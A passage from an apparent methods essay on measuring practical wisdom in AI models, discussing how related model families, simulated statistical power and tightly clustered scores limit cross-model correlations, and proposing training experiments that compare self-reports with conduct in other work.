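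But models are rarely unrelated. Versions from one company share training data, methods and graders, and some models learn from the outputs of others. If the 12 models were three near-copies from each of four families, they would provide little more information than four models. With only four models, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with almost any true correlation. Relatedness can also create a correlation. Suppose one company trains its six models both to express doubt in dilemmas and to check their work, and another company trains its six for neither. The two scores will correlate strongly across the 12 models even if neither habit affects the other.

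Running more dilemmas makes each model's score more accurate, but it doesn't add independent models. Piran simulated studies with two models from each family, assuming that wisdom scores moderately improve predictions of good decisions. Simulated studies with eight families detected the improvement 51% of the time, and those with 12 families detected it 74% of the time. When the improvement was small, studies with 12 families detected it only 36% of the time. The simulations were simpler than the planned study, so its chances of detecting an improvement could be different.

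Models' scores may also be too similar. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave nine model families a short questionnaire based on dilemmas. The families averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, and eight of the nine scored between 87 and 93. Differences this small make any ranking unreliable, as with the flanker task.

Researchers can partly work around the shortage by changing one model instead of comparing many. They could train some copies to check doubtful facts in coding work, leave others alone, and compare the two groups on dilemmas, self-reports and logs from other kinds of work. If only the self-reports and dilemma answers improved, the training would have changed how the model talks. If its conduct in other kinds of work improved too, that would be better evidence of a general ability than a correlation across a dozen related models, though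 only for that model.
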